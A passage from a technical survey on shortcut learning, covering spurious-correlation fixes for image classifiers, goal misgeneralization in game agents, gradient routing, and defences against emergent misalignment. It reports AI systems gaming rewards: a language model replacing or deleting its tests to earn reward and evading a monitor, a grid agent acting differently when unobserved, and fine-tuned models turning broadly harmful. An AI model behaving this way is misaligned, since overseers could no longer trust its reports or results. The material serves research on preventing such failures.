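Small groups are also easier to overfit. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, the best value they tried, this adds 0.27 for the 56 water birds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 land birds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy under strong weight decay from 84.6% to 90.5%, and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

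Fixed weights can also work if the network cannot memorise all the training data. After a search over weight decay and stopping times, sampling all four groups equally often scored 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. Equal sampling failed on a language task in which words such as *never* are a shortcut for contradiction, scoring 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

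### Penalising or masking the background

A designer can also mark where the shortcut is in each image. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, set A_nd to 1 if pixel d of image n should not matter and to 0 otherwise. They then added the auxiliary loss

λ Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ log p_nk)²,

where the outer sum runs over images and pixels, the inner sum runs over classes, and p_nk is the predicted probability of class k. The term is large if a slight change to a marked pixel would change the prediction. In the two-feature model, marking x₂ and penalising the squared gradient of the output gives R = w₂², the penalty that selected the intended rule exactly.

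Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade revealed the digit in training but was random in the test set. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test set, while a network trained and tested without squares scored 96%. Penalising gradients inside the squares raised the score to 96%. They also made small coloured images in which a rule about the corner pixels and a rule about the top row always gave the same label. Networks always learned the corner rule, but a penalty on the corners made them learn the top-row rule. The penalty required marking the corners on about 5% of the images, or on only 50 images if every training batch included some of them. Over a wide range of λ, the networks mixed the two rules.

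A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so the penalty can be almost zero for a network that uses only the background. Suppose x₂ is 1 for water and −1 for land, and a network's score is 5 tanh(10x₂), where tanh is a smooth step that levels off at 1 and −1. The score is 5 for water and −5 for land, but its slope at both points is about 0.0000004.

Masking closes this loophole by erasing the background before the image enters the network. In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) compared this with erasing only the network's final features at background positions. A separate network supplied the outlines of the birds. They trained on the original bird photographs and tested on Waterbirds images, using the harder task of choosing among 200 species. The table gives ordinary accuracy rather than worst-group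 accuracy.

| Network | No masking | Image masked | Final features masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 76.2% | 87.0% | 78.4% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 68.4% | 88.8% | 74.8% |

Masking the image was far more effective than masking the last layer's features. By the last layer, the features at the bird's position already contain information about its surroundings, so erasing the other positions does not exclude the background. Masking the features one stage earlier helped the two smaller convolutional networks by 2 to 4 points, but barely helped the largest.

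A network trained on images with masked backgrounds also needs masked backgrounds after training. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on images of birds against plain grey backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% on grey backgrounds but 75.2% on ordinary Waterbirds images. The gradient penalty, however, needs its extra information only during training, as does TreeReg.

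Another reason Ross and colleagues prefer the penalty is that the marks may be wrong, and a soft penalty lets the network keep using a pixel that turns out to matter. Drawing the marks also takes a lot of work. In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) produced them automatically with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and captions. They gave CLIP phrases such as "a photo of a bird", recorded which regions of each image it associated with the phrase, and penalised the classifier's gradients outside those regions. With this method, the designer only has to know that the task is about birds.

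### Small patches and few locations

Some architectures limit which image features a network can use, without needing information about where the shortcut is. A *patch-limited network* scores each small patch separately and adds up the scores, so it cannot learn rules based on overall shape or how distant parts fit together. This is probably the wrong restriction for Waterbirds, because a small patch of waves or leaves identifies the background, while recognising a water bird may require seeing its beak, legs and body together. The design suits tasks in which the intended feature is local and the shortcut spans distant parts of the image.

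*OccamNets* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) limits the number of locations instead of their size. The network predicts a class at every point of a coarse grid and averages the predictions. At points where the correct class scores below its average for the image, an auxiliary loss pushes the prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. The network also has several exits at different depths, and learned gates let easy images leave early.

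The design was also more accurate than a standard network on COCO-on-Places, which pastes objects onto scenes much as Waterbirds does. Accuracy rose from 35.6% to 43.4% when the backgrounds were unrelated to the objects' class, and hardly changed on the training pairings (84.9% to 84.0%). Accuracy on the unrelated backgrounds was 37.1% without the auxiliary loss and 35.0% with only one exit, so most of the gain required both the auxiliary loss and multiple exits.

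Another dataset contains digits with six misleading cues, including nearby letters and the digit's own colour. A standard network was 11 points more accurate when the letters matched their usual digit than when they did not, while Shrestha and colleagues' network had no gap. For colour, the gap fell only from 46 points to 35. Using fewer locations helps against a cue elsewhere in the image, but not against one on the object. It might even favour a compact shortcut, such as the grey square in Ross and colleagues' digits.

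### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that networks trained on Waterbirds learn to recognise the birds but give the background too much weight in the decision. They found that a network's score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network therefore behaves much like the two-feature model, and changing the weights of the last layer may be enough to correct it.

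They trained a network in the ordinary way, discarded its last layer, and fitted a new one on images drawn equally from the four groups, keeping the other layers fixed. The last layer receives 2,048 features, and they had only about 500 balanced images, so they also penalised the absolute values of its weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7%.

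The balanced images determine which rule the network learns, and a few hundred are enough because only one layer is retrained. Retraining every layer from scratch on the balanced set gave a worst-group accuracy of only 35.6%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but that the retrained network remains susceptible to shortcuts.

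### Where the shortcut is in the network

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of a shortcut each part of a network accounts for. They divided networks of four architectures into six blocks each, the last being the final layer. They trained some blocks on images with misleading backgrounds and the others on the same birds with random backgrounds. In the main Waterbirds experiment, the background matched the bird in more than 99% of the misleading set. Training a whole ResNet-18 on that set raised its error on random backgrounds from 2.1% to 18.2%.

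Retraining only the last layer on images with random backgrounds removed between 67% and 80% of this extra error, depending on the architecture. For the ResNet-18, an error of about 7.4% remained. Retraining the last layer can't remove all of the extra error because the earlier layers have lost some information about the birds.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also ran the opposite experiment, training only the last layer on misleading backgrounds, and this produced less than 1% of the extra error. If the earlier layers were trained on random backgrounds, the last layer has little chance to learn the shortcut.

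No single block accounted for the whole effect. On small photographs with a misleading watermark, training one middle block on clean images removed up to 76% of the extra error, but the most important block varied with the architecture and dataset. In CelebA, the next-to-last block was responsible for most of the networks' tendency to encode the shortcut, while on Waterbirds several blocks usually contributed. A designer who wants to restrict one layer would therefore have to find the right one for each case. Training a block on clean images is also more than a restriction, since it requires disambiguating data.

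### What the designer has to know

The table shows Waterbirds results that Kirichenko and colleagues collected, along with the group labels each method uses. *Just Train Twice* trains one network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong.

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images, to choose settings | 86.7% |
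| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation images, to fit the layer and choose settings | 92.9% |

Differences of a few points mean little across studies, because the score for ordinary training alone varies between 60% and 75% with the settings.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods similarly, by whether they need group labels for training, only for validation, or not at all. The need for validation labels is easy to underestimate. Sagawa and colleagues set aside about 1,200 images for validation and gave half the birds of each type a mismatched background, so this set has about 600 disambiguating images, two and a half times as many as the training set has. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that developers use such a set to choose the settings for nearly all methods, and argue that those who have one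 should also train on it.

Without a generalization set, the usual practice of choosing settings by average accuracy can fail. In Sagawa and colleagues' first table of accuracies, group DRO with standard weight decay has the highest average test accuracy, 97.4%, but its worst-group accuracy is 76.9%. The adjusted version of group DRO with strong weight decay reaches a worst-group accuracy of 90.5%.

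Ross and colleagues suggest a way to choose λ for the gradient penalty when the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images. They increase λ until the penalty and the classification loss are about equal. On their digit images, this value also gave the highest test accuracy, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. A much larger λ reduced the network to guessing. The method uses no disambiguating data, but it relies on the marks being roughly right.

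Group DRO can still help when the group labels are imperfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. Handling many shortcuts at once is harder. On the digits with six misleading cues, Shrestha and colleagues defined a group for every combination of cues, and group DRO scored 19.2%, compared with 36.8% for ordinary training.

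### When every background matches the bird

If the training set contains no mismatched images, two of the four groups are empty. A classifier that relies on the background then has a low loss on both remaining groups, so the group DRO objective does not favor the intended rule.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares several methods with and without exceptions in the training data. Two of them, CVaR DRO and LfF, need no group labels for training. CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the hardest part of the training set, and LfF gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network does poorly on.

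| Method | Worst group, 95% of backgrounds match | Worst group, all match |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 73.1% | 58.0% |
| LfF | 79.1% | 61.5% |

Both methods still help when every background matches, possibly because some backgrounds are hard to recognise, which makes the bird a more useful cue in those images. But both score more than 15 points lower than when 95% of backgrounds match.

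Methods that specify what the model should look at do better. Petryk and colleagues report that their gradient penalty improved worst-group accuracy by 15% when every training background matched the bird. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) first trains the image representation of a model like CLIP to ignore backgrounds. It reports worst-group accuracy above 90% whether 95% or all of the training backgrounds match, and describes the result with all backgrounds matching as a new record. The designer still has to know that the model should ignore the background.

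The same paper leaves last-layer retraining out of its comparison for the harder version because the method fails without mismatched images. Kirichenko and colleagues got the method to work on a network trained with no mismatched images, but they retrained the last layer on balanced data, which includes them. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. The network had learned to recognise the birds without mismatched images, and required them only to classify by bird instead of background. As with the diversity losses, a few labelled exceptions to the shortcut are enough once the network has learned the intended feature.

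On Waterbirds, much of that learning comes from ImageNet. Fitting only a last layer on features from an ImageNet network never trained on Waterbirds gave 88.7%. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead trained a network from random weights on the standard Waterbirds set, retraining the last layer reached only 53.9%. Even if the backgrounds match every bird in the Waterbirds training set, a network pretrained on ImageNet has already seen birds in many other settings.

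They also tested networks without this advantage. On coloured digits where colour always predicted the label, retraining the last layer of a small network trained from scratch raised its worst-group accuracy from zero to 77.3%. On the digit-and-object images, retraining did no better than the 61.4% it achieved with a network trained on the digits alone. When 1% of the training images had mismatched digits, a new last layer could identify the objects with high accuracy.

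## Game-playing agents that learn the wrong goal

An image classifier that relies on a shortcut gives wrong labels, but an agent that relies on one can skilfully pursue the wrong goal over many actions. Agents usually learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. Several policies can earn the same reward in training, just as several classifiers can fit the same labels.

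### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle new levels. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels, where "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

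In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but earns little reward because it acts as if it were pursuing a different goal. An agent that dies or gets stuck shows a failure of capability instead. Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward misspecification, in which the unwanted behaviour scores well. In CoinRun, the reward was correct, and the agent earned nothing for running past the coin.

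An agent that only runs right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how often this happens. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a policy that chose at random between running right and jumping or dropping to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may come from its skill at avoiding monsters. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

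Disambiguating data are easy to make in this game. When 2% of the training levels, or about 2,000, had a randomly placed coin, Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. They tested no smaller share, so less than 2% might also help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in only the rightmost fifth of the level could collect coins placed anywhere. A maze game required wider variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then retrained with the cheese spread over larger and larger regions around that corner. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

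Armstrong and colleagues, two of whom were at the company Aligned AI, used the game to test their method. Like DivDis, the method finds several candidates and then uses a little extra information to choose between them. It produced two candidate reward functions from unrewarded play in 50 new levels, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers cannot check how it produced the two candidates.

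### Behaviour and internal goals

The words "as if" in the definition matter. Langosco and colleagues' formal version compares two explanations of an agent's path τ through the environment. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward R, and the other treats it as a *device* d, a fixed rule for responding to what it observes:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards
- p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices

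Here η is the prior probability of each reward or device. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. The researchers checked this definition on paths they constructed by hand in a grid world. A path to the goal's former location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so it counted as goal-directed. A path that wandered mostly at random had values of 72 and 69, so it did not count as goal-directed.

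This test classifies behaviour and does not examine the network. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained network runs its own internal search for ways to achieve an objective.

Langosco and colleagues examined one internal quantity in a CoinRun agent, the future reward predicted by its *critic*. The critic guides the training of the *actor*, which chooses actions, and both sit on top of a shared network. The critic's predictions were highest at the end of the level, and adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An agent seeking the position its critic rated highest would have stayed at the wall, but this agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor's behaviour fits "move right", the critic's predictions fit "be at the wall", and neither fits "get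 the coin". No single goal describes the whole network, and a habit of moving right while dodging obstacles would explain the actor's behaviour just as well as a goal would.

More recent evidence shows that such agents can at least behave consistently. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. Most of the agents learned to pursue one object and then, in a second stage, another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and gave every object a score such that

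probability of choosing A over B = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ is the logistic function. Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the others. Nothing in training had required this consistency. Features of the first object also went on attracting agents after the second stage. When the two objects shared a feature, its pull grew stronger and the second object's new feature gained less, an effect that Brown and Young compare to gradient starvation.

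An agent with a goal would choose consistently, but so would a network that simply moves towards whatever looks most like its training object. Brown and Young define preferences by how often an agent reaches each object, so their finding is also about behaviour. The preferences differ between experiments. Shape usually affected their agents' choices more than colour did, while an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line went to a yellow gem instead of a red line 89% of the time.

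### From average reward to worst regret

If levels that separate the two goals are rare in training, an agent loses little by failing them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, address this by changing the training objective. Let V(π; θ) be the total reward that policy π can expect on level θ, with later rewards counting for less. Standard training aims at the *maximum expected value* over a fixed distribution Λ of training levels:

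max over π of E[V(π; θ)], with θ drawn from Λ.

The *regret* of a policy on a level is how far it falls short of the best policy for that level:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

The *minimax expected regret* objective lets an adversary choose the distribution of levels after seeing the policy:

min over π of max over Λ of E[G(π; θ)], with θ drawn from Λ.

The adversary can put all the probability on the policy's worst level, so the inner maximum is simply the largest regret on any level.

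Training rarely finds an exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two results about policies that come within a tolerance ε of it. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is ideal for the wrong goal does badly there on the intended goal. In both results, α is the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

- If α ≤ ε, some policy within ε of the maximum expected value pursues the wrong goal perfectly. It loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on a share α of levels, so its average loss is at most α.
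- Every policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the highest possible expected reward for the intended goal, on any distribution of levels open to the adversary. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle have no regret anywhere, so a policy within the tolerance has a regret of at most ε on every level.

Suppose the intended and wrong goals call for different behavior on one level in 1,000, and an agent pursuing the wrong goal loses 1 unit of reward on that level. Learning the intended goal would raise the average reward by 0.001, so training with a tolerance of 0.01 can stop without that gain. The regret on that level is 1, a hundred times the tolerance, so the second objective rules out the wrong-goal policy. The first result shows only that standard training permits the wrong goal. Whether an agent learns it depends on inductive bias, which the theory does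 not model.

Group DRO, the method that trains bird classifiers on their worst group, also focuses on the worst case, but it needs group labels. Here the adversary has to find the difficult levels itself, and nobody has to know the wrong goal in advance. Measuring regret instead of reward keeps the adversary from choosing impossible levels. If walls completely enclose the cheese in one maze, every policy earns 0 there, so the worst-case reward is 0 for good and bad policies alike. The regret on that maze is also 0, because no policy can do better, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

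### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They also ran each game with no distinguishing levels and with only distinguishing levels.

| Game | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share of distinguishing levels that standard training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
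| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Their adversaries store levels on which the current policy seems to have high regret, and the agent trains on those levels repeatedly. A simple version reuses only levels drawn from the original distribution. A more flexible version, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels. With cheese in the corner, the agent learned the intended goal under every version when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL worked best with exact regrets, which a separate program computed by solving each maze, and this combination gave the best results overall. It still worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000.

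Exact regrets are not available for most real tasks. The practical alternative is to use the highest reward the agent has ever earned on a level as an estimate of the best possible reward there. If a level has three chests within reach and the agent has always opened exactly one, its estimated regret is zero, although it is missing two chests. In keys and chests, where the agent rarely earns high rewards on distinguishing levels by chance, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than standard training.

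The weaker adversaries also failed when distinguishing levels were very rare, because few or none entered the store. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such changes, ACCEL was able to prevent the wrong goal even with no distinguishing levels in the original distribution. The method therefore needs a generator that can make distinguishing levels, rather than an existing supply of them. It also needs a correct reward on those levels, and designers may well have specified the reward badly for situations that hardly ever occur.

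### Letting only part of the network learn

Sometimes designers can recognise the wrong goal in only some of the training episodes. If they penalise it there, the agent may learn to avoid it only where they can recognise it. *Gradient routing* instead uses the designers' labels to decide which part of the network learns from an episode.

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradients by masks that depend on the example. If the network's weights fall into blocks θₖ, a simple version of the update is

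change in θₖ = −η Σ mᵢₖ ∂Lᵢ/∂θₖ, summed over examples i,

where η is the step size, Lᵢ is the loss on example i, and mᵢₖ is usually 0 or 1. Cloud and colleagues mask the gradients as they flow back through chosen layers, which has a similar effect. All the blocks still help to compute the output. After training, the designers can delete a block along with whatever it has learned. This is an architectural preference, because any block could in principle represent either behaviour.

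The test environment is a five-by-five grid with two special squares, called Diamond and Ghost. The designers want the agent to go to Diamond. An episode ends when the agent reaches either square, but the training process receives the identity of that square only if the square is under oversight, which happens with probability p. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it can behave differently when a square is not.

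The policy network has two parts, called experts, and a gate that mixes their outputs. Of the two experts, only the one for the square the agent reached learns from an episode with oversight, and the gate learns to switch that expert on. The whole network learns from other episodes as usual. After training, the designers use only the Diamond expert.

Cloud and colleagues compared routing with two simpler methods. The first gave a reward of −1 for reaching Ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching a square in any other case. Its agents avoided Ghost when it was under oversight and went to it when it was nearby and unobserved. The reward favoured this behaviour, so this was not a case of two goals fitting the reward equally well. The second method discarded every episode without oversight, and it never learned the task at 10% oversight. With routing, the Diamond expert did reasonably well at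 1% oversight, and at 5% it matched the other methods' performance at 30%.

Turning off the Ghost expert changes the network itself, so this experiment reveals more about the agent's internals than moving a coin does. It shows that the two behaviours depend on different parts of the network, but not that either part represents a goal or plans how to reach one.

### Unlabelled examples and absorption

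Routing has to affect unlabelled examples too, or the part the designers keep would learn the unwanted behaviour from them. Cloud and colleagues suggest that this happens through *absorption*. Once labelled examples have built useful features in one block, those features also reduce the error on similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less for the other blocks to learn.

A model with two weights, r and f, shows the effect and its limits. Its output is (r + f)x and its target is x, where x represents an opportunity to behave in the unwanted way. Both weights start at zero, and the designers will delete f after training. If half the examples have labels and update only f, while the rest update both weights, r grows half as fast as f. Training ends with r = 1/3 and f = 2/3, so deleting f removes two thirds of the unwanted behaviour. Discarding the labelled examples instead would remove none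 of it, because the unlabelled half is enough to teach it. But if only a tenth of the examples have labels, deleting f removes 53%, only slightly more than the 50% it would remove with no labels. Success at 1% oversight therefore needs another mechanism. In the grid world, the trained gate may have provided one by sending unlabelled episodes to the matching expert.

Evidence from larger networks is mixed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used a variant of routing to remove knowledge, such as Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the part of the network reserved for Spanish, as absorption predicts, and less of it leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In a separate test, removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia slowed its learning of other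 subjects by about 6%.

### Routing compared with a penalty

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to language models that learn to cheat for reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model returned a solution along with code to test it, and earned the reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by deleting the check that it had used each number once. An automatic monitor could detect only the replaced tests.

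Without a countermeasure, the model eventually replaced the test in most attempts. With a penalty for detected cheating, it stopped replacing the test but deleted the check in about 26% of attempts, regardless of the size of the penalty. Developers who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating.

For routing, Ward and colleagues added two sets of neurons to the model, one to keep and one to delete. When the model was caught cheating, it still received the reward, but only the set to be deleted was changed. Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated in any way, and its success rate on puzzles with no test to tamper with was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When both sets learned from all attempts, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after one set was deleted, so routing was responsible for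 most of the improvement.

Absorption may not explain this result. Replacing the test continued to earn high reward, so the model had little to gain from trying other ways to cheat and never developed undetectable ones. The penalty, by contrast, had removed that easy source of reward, so there was more to gain from finding undetectable ways to cheat. In some smaller experiments, however, models cheated undetectably throughout training, and deletion still reduced this cheating. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak.

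Their choice of tasks favours routing, because penalties were known to produce undetected cheating on those tasks. They did not measure how common such tasks are. Routing also often left models worse at the intended task than a penalty did. Honest attempts train both sets of neurons, so deleting one set removes some of the useful skill. If a model starts to cheat in every attempt during training, it produces no honest solutions to learn from.

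## Language models that turn broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change how a language model behaves on subjects that aren't in the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers named this *emergent misalignment* (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Researchers have since tried to prevent it with penalties, changes to the network's computation during training, and extra data.

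### Harmful in one domain or in all of them

A model trained on the insecure-code examples could learn to write insecure code but otherwise behave well, or it could learn to behave badly everywhere. Both rules fit the examples because every example is a coding task, and the rules differ only on other subjects. Few developers would want a model that writes insecure code, but researchers usually treat the narrow rule as the intended one because a method that blocked all learning would also prevent broad harm. If the model still learns the narrow behaviour, the method has done more than block learning.

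The usual generalization set consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Fine-tuning may favour the broad solution because it is easier to learn. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an argument that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and reaches a lower loss. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) adds that it requires smaller changes to the weights. Intuitively, to harm only people who ask for code, a model must learn an exception for everyone else as well as a general tendency to do harm, whereas the broad solution requires only the tendency.

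A rival explanation is that fine-tuning of any kind erodes a model's earlier safety training. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, training a small model on secure code raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.08% to 1.3%, while insecure code raised it to 4.0%. Erosion may therefore explain part of the effect.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a different learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of training steps changes over time, would lead to a less harmful solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on risky financial advice using 29 schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the step size, which might move training from one solution to another. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

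On 24 test questions, the largest such gap was about 17 points out of 100. On sets of 200 and 320 questions, it was between 1.5 and 4.1 points, so the 17-point gap was probably noise. Runs that fitted the financial advice better were generally more misaligned. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and it does not rule out a narrow solution. All the schedules minimised the same loss, which contained nothing to favour the narrow rule.

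### Five kinds of defence on the same data

Kaczér and colleagues compared defences that a company could use when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security.

The *KL penalty* keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model:

L = L_CE(θ) + λ·D_KL(θ, θ₀).

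Here θ is the model in training, θ₀ is the original model, and L_CE is the usual loss for predicting the next word. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions on the training text. Shamsi and colleagues used the same divergence to make classifiers disagree.

A penalty on *activation distance* applies the same idea inside the network:

L = L_CE(θ) + λ‖x_θ − x_θ₀‖²,

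where x joins the activations from every fifth layer into one long vector.

*Persona-vector steering* changes the computation instead of the loss. Kaczér and colleagues recorded a model's average activations when it answered under instructions to be evil, and subtracted its average activations under instructions to be helpful. They added a multiple of the resulting vector e to the activations at one layer throughout training:

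h̃ = h + αe.

The researchers removed the steering vector after training. A simple calculation shows how adding harmfulness during training can reduce how much of it the model learns. Suppose that fitting the harmful data takes one unit of activation along e, of which the model's weights supply a and steering supplies s. Training drives a + s towards 1, so a ends at 1 − s. Without steering, a ends at 1. With s = 0.8, the weights learn only 0.2, which is all that remains once the vector is removed. Like gradient routing, this method puts the unwanted behaviour in a part that developers can remove.

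*Inoculation prompting* does something similar with a written instruction. During training, the instruction describes the model as an evil, malicious assistant, so learning the harmful answers requires less change to the weights. The developers remove the instruction after training.

The remaining defence mixes harmless conversations into the training data. Kaczér and colleagues compared random conversations with ones selected by the score

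s = (L_mis − L_aligned)/(L_aligned + ε),

where L_aligned is the original model's loss on the answer, L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant. An answer with losses of 0.5 and 1.5 scores about 2, which means that the misaligned models find it much less likely. They also filtered out refusals, which would otherwise have dominated the selection and made the model's answers less coherent. The misaligned models came from other domains than the one under test.

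The table shows results for the 7B model trained on legal advice, with safe conversations amounting to 5% of the data.

| Defence | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Misaligned on legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| KL penalty | 2.2% | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| Activation distance | 26.8% | 19.9% | 22.0% |
| Persona-vector steering | 1.0% | 5.7% | 3.9% |
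| Inoculation prompting | 16.5% | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Random safe data | 2.3% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| Selected safe data | 0.8% | 15.0% | 21.7% |

The KL penalty and steering prevented most of the broad harm, but also much of the narrow behaviour the model was supposed to learn. Only safe data removed the broad behaviour while leaving the narrow one almost unchanged. This fits the pattern in the earlier cases, because the safe conversations are disambiguating data. A model that gives bad advice only about law predicts them better than a model that behaves badly everywhere.

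Across the four datasets, steering reduced broad misalignment by 96.6% on average, and selected safe data reduced it by 94.3%. Steering did not always block the narrow behaviour. With steering, the model trained on code still gave misaligned answers to 51.3% of coding questions, compared with 51.6% without a defence, while its rate on general questions fell to 0.08%. Each figure comes from one training run, so small differences mean little.

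The activation penalty did nothing useful at any of the values of λ that Kaczér and colleagues tried, possibly because it penalizes every direction of change equally, as ordinary weight decay does. If broad harm depends on a few directions in a very large space, a model can move along them without adding much to the total distance.

### What the defences cost on harmless tasks

A company would apply these defences to all its customers, most of whom have no harmful data. Kaczér and colleagues therefore trained models on three harmless tasks: arithmetic with the meanings of the operation symbols swapped, question answering in Faroese, and school mathematics, for which they trained a 3B model by reinforcement learning.

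| Defence | Redefined arithmetic | Faroese | Mathematics by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 66.3% |
| None | 30.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Persona-vector steering | 34.9% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 34.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Selected safe data | 36.1% | 40.3% | – |
| Random safe data | 28.5% | 40.9% | 91.3% |

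The KL penalty completely prevented the model from learning the new arithmetic. A calculation for a single word shows why this could happen. Let q be the probability that the original model gives to the correct next word, and p the probability after training. If the other words keep their relative probabilities, the total loss for that word is

−log p + λ[p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

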